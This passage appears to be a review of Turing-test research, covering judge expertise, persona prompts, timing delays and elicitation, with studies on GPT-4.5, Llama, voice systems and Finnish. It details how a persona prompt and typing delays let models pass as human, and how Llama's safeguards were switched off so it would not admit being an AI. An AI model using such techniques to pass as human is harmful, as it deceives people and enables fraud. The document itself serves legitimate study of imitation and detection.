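The three-party form alone cannot explain this. By the calculation above, judges who could tell GPT-4 from people as well as those in the 2024 test would have been right in about 59% of three-party games, far below 97%. Several other things differed. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to make grammatical errors, while the successful prompts asked for slang and a casual manner. Temtsin and colleagues' judges sat in a supervised laboratory and took as long as they wanted. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, was also older than GPT-4.5. Nobody has varied these factors one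 at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown, although the effect of prompts in other experiments makes the formal style a likely cause.

### Are short tests with lay judges too easy?

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the usual five-minute limit comes from a misreading of Turing's prediction and stops judges from examining the witnesses properly. When their judges could choose how long to take, they took about 14 minutes on average to find the machine and 24 minutes in the man–woman game. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. They recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for tests that compare a machine with chance.

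Rahimov and colleagues also criticize the use of judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Nobody checked that the participants understood the rules or paid them more for right answers. Participants switched between judging and being a witness, which may have confused them. They also failed to identify ELIZA as a machine in about a quarter of its games, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that the set-up was flawed.

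Jones and Bergen reply that most people regard a lay judge and a five-minute limit as the standard test, and that five minutes was long enough for judges to recognise ELIZA. They add that both models again did at least as well as the human witnesses in the 15-minute study. They also note that judges who reported knowing more about language models, or using chatbots more often, were no more accurate.

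The reply is convincing about time, at least up to fifteen minutes, which is within the range that Temtsin and colleagues recommend. In their own data, the length of a game had no clear effect on whether the judge was right. The reply is weaker on the judges, because people's reports of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for testing specialists. Jones and Bergen accept that experts, judges with money at stake or judges who practise with feedback might do better. Their results describe people with ordinary motivation. This is a reasonable model of someone chatting with a stranger online, though that person would usually have less reason to be suspicious than a judge in an experiment.

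### A newer model in Finnish, and a test among friends

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report on 36 three-party games they ran in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. They preregistered a prediction that the judges would win, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. The prediction was wrong. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

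Judges typically asked only about five questions per game, although the games took between 30 and 100 minutes. They sent one written question at a time to both witnesses, and each participant was also answering another judge's questions on the same screen. The software told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could write about the same amount, which removed length as a possible clue. With only 33 definite verdicts, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 35% and 67%.

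The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. In 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these judgments were correct, while 15 were wrong and 6 were unsure. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the judges had an outdated idea of what a model can write. The players of "Human or Not?" who took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human seem to have made the same error three years earlier.

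In all of these tests the judge and the witnesses were strangers or close to it. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine can pass for a particular person among people who know him. They built a system on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and gave it the lead author's autobiography, a personality test and more than ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues had up to ten minutes to tell him from the system, and 13 of 20 succeeded. In ten further games the system competed with a friend who was also imitating him, and the judges mistook the system for him in seven.

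These numbers are too small to show whether the judges did better than guessing. The rules also make the impostor harder to detect, because they set a topic for each round and discourage questions that only the real person could answer. Even with human impostors, judges in groups of three people who knew each other well found the right person in only 17 of 30 games, so it is apparently hard to recognise a friend from ten minutes of typed conversation whether or not a machine is involved.

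### From text to voice

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud instead of typing. The nine included voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

The judges in this test listened to recordings instead of taking part in live conversations. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, and 397 other people made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

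The design favoured the machines in several ways. Listeners could not ask questions. The researchers gave many of the systems a role to play, discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses and the volume. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems could not yet interrupt naturally. Every system still did far worse than the people. Students had taken GPT-4o for a human in 77% of typed conversations, but no system, including GPT-4o, got above 31% in speech.

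To find out why, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to humans in logical coherence and in remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and emotion, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". They also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. A persona prompt can correct this polite, formal manner in text, but the sound of a voice is a separate problem. Success in typed conversation therefore did not carry over to speech for these systems, all from 2025 or earlier.

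## What makes a judge skilled

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, students picked out the human 61% of the time across all machines, compared with 47% for online workers. Both groups played by the same rules against almost the same machines, so the students look like better judges, but it is unclear what they were better at.

A judge's expertise may be knowledge of the subject of the conversation, knowledge of how language models write, skill at thinking of revealing questions, or practice on games where the judge was told the right answer afterwards. A person can have one of these without the others. A chemist who has never used a chatbot can check an answer about chemistry without recognising a chatbot's style. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise the style at once and still ask questions that reveal little.

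### Students and online workers

Jones and Bergen tested six machine witnesses: GPT-4.5 and Llama, each with and without the persona prompt, plus GPT-4o and ELIZA. The students were more accurate against all six, by between 6 percentage points (GPT-4.5 with the persona) and 21 (Llama without it).

The students' shared experience may be part of the explanation. Jones and Bergen suggest that a student judge could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. An online worker doesn't share this kind of knowledge with a stranger who might live anywhere.

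Students also asked more logic and maths questions, while online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because students did better in all but one of the researchers' question categories. The gap was widest in games with questions about logic, maths or current events.

Another possible explanation is that students are easier to recognise as human than online workers are. The student judges compared the machine with other students, while the online workers compared it with other online workers. The machine's persona may have mattered too, because next to its youthful slang, a 39-year-old online worker might seem less like most people's idea of a human chatting online than a 21-year-old would. To separate the effects of judges and witnesses, an experimenter would need to have students judge online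 workers and online workers judge students.

### Six tasks and 1,916 judges

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, September 2025), a much larger study, held the witnesses' answers fixed. It first collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, then used them in 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones.

Three of the tasks concerned language. People and programs wrote captions for photographs, gave the first word that a cue word brought to mind, and held 24-message conversations. For the cue "memorable", for example, a person answered "nice" and the language model GPT-2 answered "delightful". The other three tasks concerned vision. In one, people and programs chose the dominant colour of a picture from eleven options. In another, they named three things in a picture. In the last, judges watched yellow circles move across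 a picture and decided whether the circles showed where a person had looked or where a program predicted a person would look.

Judges saw a finished answer or conversation and labelled its source as human or machine. They could not ask questions. Half of the answers came from humans and half from machines. The table shows how often the judges were right, and its last column gives the results of simple automatic judges trained on answers labelled with their true source.

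| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average, human judges | Average, automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% | 94% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Dominant colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | lower than people |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

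People did only a little better than chance on every task. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.34 for both captions and conversations, the same as for judges of GPT-4 in the 2024 two-party test. These averages combine results for good and bad imitators. For example, judges recognised 60% of the captions by the program ClipCap but only 37% of those by BLIP. Zhang and colleagues also ran a newer model, GPT-4o, on all six tasks, and the judges' average accuracy ranged from 44%, for naming objects, to 56%.

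Zhang and colleagues checked whether carelessness explained the judges' low scores. They mixed in answers that no person would give, such as a caption made of one word repeated, and judges recognised more than 75% of these on average. They also repeated the tests in their laboratory, where they could supervise the judges. The laboratory judges did about as well as the online ones on captions and word associations, and slightly better on conversations. Supervision therefore helped a little where there was more to read, but lack of attention cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

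Judges' gender and level of education made no significant difference to the language results. Neither did telling judges that exactly half of the answers came from people.

Judges did better when they had a person to compare the machine with. In conversations between two machines, they recognised 43% of the speakers as machines. When a machine talked to a person, they recognised 56% of the machines and 68% of the people. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that judges are better at comparing two speakers than at assessing one alone, which is also an argument for the three-party test.

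### Familiarity with how models write

Zhang and colleagues gave the same tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other judges did. Their accuracy on human answers was not significantly different. This suggests that the experts were better at telling the two apart, not just more inclined to answer "machine", although with only 33 experts the study could have missed a small rise in how often people were mistaken for machines.

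Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent link between accuracy and judges' own reports of what they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues set out to recruit experts, whereas Jones and Bergen's pool of psychology students and online workers probably contained few. If almost everyone in a sample knows little, differences in their knowledge will hardly affect their scores. Self-reports can also be unreliable. Students who thought they had judged well usually had, but among the online workers there was no relation between estimated and actual accuracy.

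The machines also differed. Most of the conversations in the study with the experts came from older systems with recognisable habits, and nobody had told those systems how to write like a particular young person. People who use chatbots learn how they normally sound, but the persona prompt changes that. Their experience may therefore help much less against GPT-4.5 with a persona, or may even mislead them, as it did the judges who thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI.

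Familiarity with models also goes out of date. The Finnish judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human knew Finnish well, but they lacked recent experience of what models could do in it.

### Knowledge of the subject

People averaged 57% at judging both conversations and eye movements, even though everyone has a lifetime's experience of conversation and almost nobody has any of reading eye movements. If knowledge of the subject were the main thing a judge needed, people should have judged conversations much better.

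This comparison is only suggestive, because different programs produced the answers in each task and some may have been better imitators. But other results in the same study show how little the judges understood about eye movements. When Zhang and colleagues took a person's eye movements from one picture and laid them over another, judges did no better than chance. They noticed something wrong only when the circle stayed on one random spot throughout, and then 82% of the time. An automatic judge given only the positions of the first ten circles was right about 80% of the time, so people's eye movements clearly differed from the programs' predictions in ways the human judges didn't know to look for.

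Judges' accuracy varied somewhat with the topic of conversation, averaging 60% when the speakers discussed technology and 53% when they discussed music. Zhang and colleagues point out that a conversation about medieval history, string theory or basketball might turn out differently depending on whether the judge and the witnesses knew the subject.

Knowing a subject mainly lets a judge tell a good answer from a bad one, which may not help in an imitation test. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake it for a wolf, a judge can identify a program by its correct answer, "dog". The judge therefore has to know which mistakes people make as well as the right answer.

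To measure how much the quality of a program's captions differs from their resemblance to human writing, the researchers compared judges' accuracy with two standard image-caption scores, BLEU and CIDEr. Both scores measure how much a program's caption overlaps with human-written captions for the same picture. CIDEr gives more weight to words that are informative about that picture than to words common to all kinds of captions. If a high score meant a good imitation, the programs with the highest scores would be the hardest to detect.

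Programs with higher scores were not always harder for judges to recognise. GIT scored higher than BLIP, but judges found BLIP harder to recognise. BLIP and another program, OFA, were about equally hard to recognise, although their scores differed. Large general models, including GPT-4o, were no easier to detect than older programs built only for captions, and some were harder. GPT-4 described one picture accurately, as people did, but missed what made it striking to them.

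Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a "minimal correlation" between imitation and conventional measures of performance. The evidence for such a general claim is narrow, since they compared captioning programs on only one of the six tasks. Researchers cannot assume that a program with high conventional scores will imitate humans well, but the two can go together. In the object-naming task, Detectron had excellent scores on the standard measure and was also by far the best imitator, with judges taking its answers for human 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best program.

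### Technique in questioning

A judge who reads a finished transcript can use only what the speakers happened to say. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app for live three-party games to see what changes when judges can ask their own questions. Twenty people took part in ten conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In seven, the model imitated a person, with an invented life story such as that of a prize-winning chef named Mia. In the other three, the person imitated a machine. The judges were right in all ten, after an average of two or three questions.

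Guessing would produce ten correct verdicts out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so the judges could almost certainly tell the difference. Good questions may have helped them, but so may other clues. The model sometimes refused a question about politics or violence and explained that it was an AI program. The researchers limited the length of the machine's replies and delayed them, but the replies still differed in length and timing from those of the people, who typed on their phones.

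The researchers then replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and switched off its safeguards so that it would not reveal that it was an AI. In 188 new trials with 28 participants, judges no longer had a perfect record. At least some of the earlier success had therefore depended on a weakness that could be removed, and a judge who relied only on provoking refusals would no longer have had a working method.

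With Llama, judges became more accurate as the number of exchanges grew, up to the maximum of eight. The accuracy of people who read transcripts rose only slightly as they saw more of a conversation. The pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues doubled the conversations to 48 messages, although the newest language models became somewhat less convincing. The difference may arise because a judge who suspects something can use the next question to test it, while more small talk gives a reader more of the same evidence.

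A judge can ask questions that are hard for people. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model can easily discuss technical terms from chemistry or physics that would defeat most human witnesses. A fluent explanation of such a term is stronger evidence of a model than a failure is of a human, though ignorance is still a good sign that the witness is human.

Strange messages and jailbreaks were associated with the highest accuracy in Jones and Bergen's games. But judges chose their own questions, so the results cannot show whether these techniques work or whether better judges happened to use them. Experimenters could test whether an instruction to send a jailbreak improves accuracy by giving it to a random half of the judges. Jones and Bergen propose studying whether people can learn such techniques. Even if they can, the benefit may not last, because a developer can train a model to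 ignore jailbreaks, or a prompt can describe how a puzzled teenager would react to one.

### Practice with feedback

People get little practice in everyday life at telling machines from humans. Someone who suspects that a machine wrote an online review rarely finds out whether they were right, and Jones and Bergen's judges never found out whether their verdicts were correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained judges by telling them after each answer whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. Accuracy rose slightly, for instance from 57.5% to 62% in the eye-movement task, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides at best weak support for the idea that people can be trained. The training was also very short, at 16 conversations or 40 captions, so the experiment does not show that they cannot be.

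Much more practice can make a judge more skilled, as the automatic judges show. Each was a support vector machine, a simple method that represents every answer as a list of numbers and finds the boundary that best separates human from machine answers in its training examples. The caption judge trained on thousands of captions. It had no access to the photographs, so it could not check whether a caption was accurate, but it was still right 78% of the time. The conversation judge was given only single sentences and was right 66% of the time, while people who could read many messages were right 57% of the time.

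These automatic judges had no subject knowledge and could not ask questions, so they relied entirely on labelled examples. When the researchers trained them on only as many examples as people had received, much of their advantage disappeared. People then did better on captions and colours, and about equally well on conversations, while the automatic judges kept their lead on word associations, objects and eye movements. A person who already has a good idea of how people write captions evidently needs fewer examples than a program without that knowledge, but the program can go on learning from thousands.

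The highest score in *Can You Spot the Bot?* partly reflects a similarity between the judges and the programs they judged. The paper, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that automatic judges caught 91% of the machines' word associations while people caught only 47%, and concludes that machines are much better than people at spotting each other. Three of the five programs in that task chose their answers by looking for the word closest to the cue in a numerical map of word meanings, and the automatic judges measured the distance between cue and answer in maps of the same kind. When a judge happened to use the same map as the program, it was almost always right. Zhang and colleagues reduced this advantage, but did not remove it, by combining three judges with different maps.

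Practice at judging one program also helps less with another. The researchers trained automatic judges on all but one of the programs and tested them on the one left out. The judges' accuracy fell, though it was still higher than people's for captions and word associations and only slightly lower for conversations. A human judge who has practised on last year's models could have the same difficulty with a new one.

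It is also unclear what a human trainee should learn. Zhang and colleagues compared punctuation, word frequency, parts of speech, and word and sentence length, and found no feature or set of features that reliably separated people from machines across the tasks. The automatic judges presumably combined many weak signs, and such a combination is hard to turn into a rule that someone can remember.

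People and automatic judges also seem to use different cues. Of the language models in the conversation task, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot fooled people most but was the easiest for the automatic judge to detect. When two copies of it talked to each other, people took them for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two real people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attend to whether a conversation makes sense as a whole and miss statistical patterns within single sentences. If so, the most useful training might direct their attention to wording they normally ignore.

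A language model can act as a judge without special training. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label the same answers. It was nearly 10 percentage points worse than people on captions, slightly better on word associations and better on all three vision tasks. On conversations it did badly until the researchers included one labelled example in the prompt, after which it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines. It then did well when a person talked to a machine, but was close to chance when both speakers were people or both were machines. The example paired a person with a machine, so ChatGPT may have learned to expect one of each.

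### Designing a test for skilled judges

A more demanding test would use specialist judges, pay them for correct verdicts, let them practise with feedback and, as Jones and Bergen suggest, give them an hour or more per game. If a machine won half its games under these conditions, that would be much stronger evidence of close imitation than the same result with students after five minutes.

If a test made all these changes together and the judges began to win, nobody would know which change was responsible, so an experiment that aims to explain skill would need to vary them separately. It could measure knowledge of language models with a quiz rather than self-ratings, and assign questioning strategies at random. Judges who practised would need to face a different model in the final test, since otherwise they might only have learned to recognise the one they practised on.

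An experiment comparing trained and untrained judges needs about 390 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 60%, and more if each judge plays several games. At an hour per game, that is nearly 800 hours of conversation, with two people occupied throughout.

Experimenters need to think as carefully about the human witnesses as about the judges. A specialist who questions a bored student about physics will identify the human quickly, because the student won't know the answers. If the human witness is a physicist, the same questions may reveal little. Longer games also give human witnesses more time to lose interest, which Zhang and colleagues cited as one reason for keeping their conversations short. A machine doesn't get tired of answering, so unless the experimenter pays the human witnesses to be convincing, a longer test could make the machine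 look better for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

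## How much effort goes into making the model imitate

A score in an imitation test depends on the people who prepare the machine as well as on the judge. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with a persona prompt and 36% without one.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompting, training or tools. A model tested with little elicitation may fail for reasons that are easy to fix, so a test result means little unless we know how much elicitation was done.

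### What is under test

The witness that won 73% of its games consisted of GPT-4.5, a long prompt and software that controlled its timing. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, prints the full prompt.

The persona part describes a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, has limited knowledge of the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It also sets rules for typing. Most replies should have fewer than five words, no sentence should end with a full stop, and words like "don't" should have no apostrophe. Slang such as "ngl" ("not gonna lie") should appear only now and then.

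The rest of the prompt supplies shared knowledge, including the look of the chat window, songs in the charts and news from November 2024 to March 2025. The models' training data ended before these events, so a question about last week's news could otherwise have given them away.

For each game, the software added a common American first name, a city and the languages the character spoke. In the student study the city was always San Diego. In the online study the software favoured cities where people were likely to be available at that hour. It also gave the model the local time and the time left in the game before every message.

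The software delayed each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply to imitate typing, 0.03 seconds per character of the judge's message to imitate reading, and a random pause to imitate thinking. Without the random pause, the delay for a 30-character answer to a 50-character question was about 11.5 seconds.

Most of this help removes clues that have little to do with conversation. A judge who identifies a machine by its half-second replies has learned nothing about how well it talks. The persona, however, changes what the model says and how it says it.

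### The search for a prompt

Jones and Bergen first tested five prompts and seven language models on their public website, turingtest.live. The best performers were this persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers used them in the main experiment.

Picking the best of many combinations usually exaggerates how good the winner is, because some of its lead is luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by testing the winners again on new people, so the 73% is a fair estimate for this model with this prompt. It is still the score of a selected machine. (Companies select among versions of a model in a similar way before entering public rankings, as "Preference votes between models" describes.)

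### With and without a persona

To measure the persona's effect, Jones and Bergen also ran games without it. Instead, they told the model in two sentences that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. The table shows how often each machine won.

| Machine | Students, no persona | Online workers, no persona | Both groups, no persona | Both groups, with persona |
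|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% | does not apply |

The models without a persona still had the same news, local facts and delays as the models with one. Their prompt also included instructions to keep most messages under 30 characters and never to suggest that they were an AI. The gap between 36% and 73% therefore comes from the persona and its way of typing, and a model with no preparation would probably have done worse than 36%.

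Adding a few lines to the prompt describing a teenage persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. That 37-point gain is much larger than the 13-point gap between GPT-4.5 without the persona and ELIZA, a 1960s program that scored 23%. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. For GPT-4.5, this is partly because the samples were small. If we pool the two groups and treat the games as independent, a lead as large as GPT-4.5's over ELIZA would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. GPT-4.5 without a persona was probably slightly more convincing than ELIZA.

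The persona also revealed a difference between the two main models. They looked about equally good with only the short instruction, at 36% and 38%, but GPT-4.5 was clearly better with the persona.

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o only as a baseline and never gave it the persona in these games, so its 21% win rate, no better than ELIZA's, is a misleading measure of how well it can imitate a person. In the earlier two-party test, GPT-4o did have a persona, and its score among students was roughly equivalent to a three-party win rate of 55%, compared with 17% among students in these games.

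### Why a failure after little elicitation says little

A single success under fair conditions shows that a model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the preparation it was given. For example, GPT-4-Turbo failed almost completely in Temtsin and colleagues' test, where its prompt asked for formal language. That result is good evidence of how the model performs with such a prompt, but weak evidence of the best imitation it could have produced.

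Safety researchers have the same problem when they test whether a model can do something dangerous, since a careless test may make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published guidance called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It lists techniques such as better prompts, access to outside tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It also cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

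In 2026, AISI reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests only after using at least 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A test with a smaller token budget would have counted these tasks as failures. According to The Decoder, newer models gained the most from larger budgets in AISI's study. Similarly, the persona in Jones and Bergen's games helped GPT-4.5 more than Llama.

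The comparison is imperfect because more thinking time helps a model find the answer to a hard problem, whereas GPT-4.5 could already write like a teenager and needed to be told to. Elicitation for an imitation test also has to make the model hide some of its abilities. For example, the persona prompt tells the model not to pretend to wide knowledge, an instruction that would hurt its score on an exam.

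No amount of searching can prove that a better prompt does not exist. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and suggests judging how much is enough by the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to pass as human can easily copy a published persona prompt, so the 73% is the relevant figure for fraud. The figures without a persona better indicate how human a chatbot seems when nobody has told it to play a character, although the models' task was still to pass as human.

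### Whose insight does the score measure?

The persona has a large effect, but someone had to realise that judges expect an AI to be polite, wordy and well informed, and that a bored teenager would therefore seem human. If that insight came from the person who wrote the prompt, the 73% may partly measure that person's understanding of people.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference". In the published version they accept that the models' failure without the persona is significant, but they still give three reasons why the need for a prompt does not undermine the result.

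The better reply to the comparison with ELIZA is that a persona prompt contains far less of the performance than ELIZA's script does. Weizenbaum's rules determine how ELIZA turns a user's sentence into a reply, whereas the persona prompt gives only a general description, from which GPT-4.5 had to generate suitable replies to the openings of more than 250 judges. The model clearly contributed something, because Llama did worse with the same prompt. Another reply is that all AI systems need instructions of some kind. This is true but weaker, because ELIZA also follows instructions that a person wrote, and nobody credits it with understanding people when it fools a judge, since Weizenbaum did the thinking.

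They also point out that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. The models without a persona, which were prompted to convince the judge and hide that they were AIs, failed for less trivial reasons.

Their third reason is that developers could train a model to behave this way without any prompt. This seems right in principle, and researchers have begun to test it, with mixed results. Even if it works, someone still has to choose what to train the model on, so people would still contribute, but at an earlier stage.

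Bergen says in UC San Diego's article on the study that the models are able to appear human, but may be less able to figure out what that would take. The games with the persona test the first ability, and the games without it test the second. A researcher could test the second ability more directly by letting a model write its own persona, try it on some judges, read their verdicts and revise it before facing new judges.

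Bergen's remark also applies to models that are now old. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so their results do not show whether it, or any later model, could have come up with a convincing character on its own.

### Does assistant training make text less human?

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The second stage, often called instruction tuning, could explain why models need a persona, since it teaches them the polite and thorough manner that judges associate with AI.

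In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models, most of them small, write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky or Reddit, each in the manner of a particular user. They then trained an automatic judge to tell the models' replies from people's.

When the models had only a description of the user, the judge was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the extra training introduces regular stylistic habits that make text look more machine-written. This is plausible, but only two model families, Llama and Mistral, appeared in both forms, and the two Mistral models were different versions. Other comparisons between base and tuned models could partly reflect differences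 between the companies that made them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like than the 8-billion one.

Pagan and colleagues then added more help in steps:

- The description of the user's interests and manner made almost no difference compared with a plain request for a reply.
- Ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the judge's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
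- Earlier posts by the user on related subjects lowered it by roughly another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning (further training on the platform's own posts) had mixed effects. It helped instruction-tuned models, but made several base models easier to detect.

The judge was still right about 70–80% of the time with the best combination for each model, even when each reply was the most human-looking of 20 attempts. The total variation distance between the models' replies and people's is therefore at least 0.4 to 0.6, by the formula for a single text.

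Two differences between the studies may explain why a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but made no difference here. Pagan and colleagues used an automatic judge, which can pick up patterns that people miss. Their personas also summarised what a user was like, while Jones and Bergen's prompt included exact rules about full stops, apostrophes and length. Those rules are more like the examples of earlier replies, which did help. Jones and Bergen did not test the character and the typing rules separately, so the rules may have produced most of the improvement.

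As replies became harder to detect as machine-written, they became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. On Reddit, the typical similarity score fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

### How far training can repair it

Other results for fine-tuning are more encouraging. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared social media posts by people with posts by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the model's emoji use from about eleven times the human rate to 1.6 times, and its average post length from 230 characters to 150, compared with 140 for people. The model's misspelling rate rose from about a third of the human rate to almost the same rate. However, the model used too few hashtags before fine-tuning and even fewer afterwards.

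These figures are compatible with the results of Pagan and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini is an instruction-tuned model, the kind that gained most from fine-tuning in their study. A model can also match people's average on each feature but combine the features in ways that people don't, and a good automatic judge can detect those combinations.

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained models specifically to seem human in conversation. Jones and Bergen cite this work when they argue that training could replace the prompt. Hasan and colleagues started with 557 of Jones and Bergen's games. GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guessed which witness was human and gave its reasons. The team reduced these reasons to 32 statements, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining." GPT-5 then rated every conversation on each statement, and a simple statistical model learned how much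 weight to give each rating. This model distinguished humans from machines 77% of the time, and did almost as well with only 16 statements.

The researchers generated 12,600 conversations in which models played patients talking to a doctor, scored them this way, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. To check the result, they had 69 online workers play the doctor, chat with two machines side by side and say which seemed more human. Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 54% before the training and 62% after it. GPT-4o-mini scored 34%.

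The training probably helped, though eight points is a modest gain with just over 200 comparisons per model. Every machine in the comparison had a persona prompt, so the result does not show that training can replace one. Nor does it show that the trained model could pass for a person, because the judges only compared machines with other machines. A direct test would put a trained model with no persona into three-party games against people.

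The first half of the experiment may matter more for the dispute about insight. GPT-5 was given no description of what makes a conversation seem human, yet its reasons led to a list much like the criteria the online workers later gave, including brevity, casual language and small mistakes. Although people designed the procedure and supplied the correct answers that set the weights, the result suggests that models can identify much of what seems human if they have transcripts to learn from. It also suggests that GPT-4.5 may have failed without a persona partly because it had no such feedback.

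### The human side needs effort too

Jones and Bergen put a good deal of effort into preparing the machine but very little into preparing the people it competed against. Like the models without a persona, the human witnesses had the basic goal of convincing the judge that they were human. They had no character to play and received no advice on how to write, and their pay or course credit did not depend on winning.

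People beat GPT-4.5 in 64% of games when neither side had a persona, but GPT-4.5 won 73% when only it had one. Jones and Bergen did not run games in which both sides had a persona, so the 73% comes from comparing a carefully prepared machine with unprepared people.

Coaching might help people considerably. A coach could tell human witnesses to answer every question directly and admit ignorance readily, because judges' verdicts were most often right when based on these signs. Students could also mention campus places that outsiders would not know. An experimenter could select the most convincing people in a trial round, just as Jones and Bergen selected the most convincing models and prompt.

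Whether to coach the human participants too depends on the purpose of the test. Uncoached participants suit a test of whether a model can pass for a person online, because the ordinary people it would be compared with have had no coaching. But if the claim is that a machine can match the best that people can do, the participants should have the same chance to prepare.

### Reading a result by judge and preparation

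Preparation and judge skill also affect each other. A fixed persona is easy to recognise once a judge knows about it, because few people always leave out both full stops and apostrophes. Each of Jones and Bergen's judges was scheduled to meet the persona twice, once with GPT-4.5 and once with Llama. They were not clearly more accurate the second time, but they had no feedback between games. Judges given feedback might spot the pattern after a few games, and the experimenters would then need to vary the persona.

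The games without a persona show how much the choice of judges can matter. With the same preparation, Llama won 47% of games when online workers judged, which is not significantly below chance and so roughly a pass, but only 26% when students judged, which is a clear failure.

In the table below, a pass means that judges did no better than chance over enough games to be informative, and that they could detect a weak machine such as ELIZA. A fail means that they reliably identified the machine.

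| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak judge** | **Pass:** the model seems human to casual judges with little help, though they may be missing large differences. **Fail:** the model's usual manner gives it away, but a better prompt might fix this. | **Pass:** someone who makes the effort can use the model to fool ordinary people. **Fail:** strong evidence that the model imitates people badly, since even easy judges detect it at its best. |
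| **Skilled judge** | **Pass:** the most impressive result, because the model imitates people closely and needed little help to do so. **Fail:** the least informative result, because better preparation might change it and ordinary judges might not notice the difference. | **Pass:** strong evidence that the model can imitate people closely in this kind of conversation. **Fail:** a detectable difference remains despite the preparation, but the model may still fool ordinary people. |

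## How to read a result near chance

When Llama played with the persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the student judges mistook it for the human in 49 of 108 games. They picked the real person in the other 59, an accuracy of 55%. A score this close to 50% has four possible explanations, and an experimenter can check each one.

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
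| The judges guessed or did not try | Include a weak machine that attentive judges should catch |
| There were too few games | Calculate which true accuracies are compatible with the counts |
| The judges missed a real difference | Give the same conversations to a better judge, human or automatic |
| There was little difference to find | See whether several strong judges also fail, with enough games to be sure |

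More than one explanation can apply to the same test.

### Whether the judges were trying

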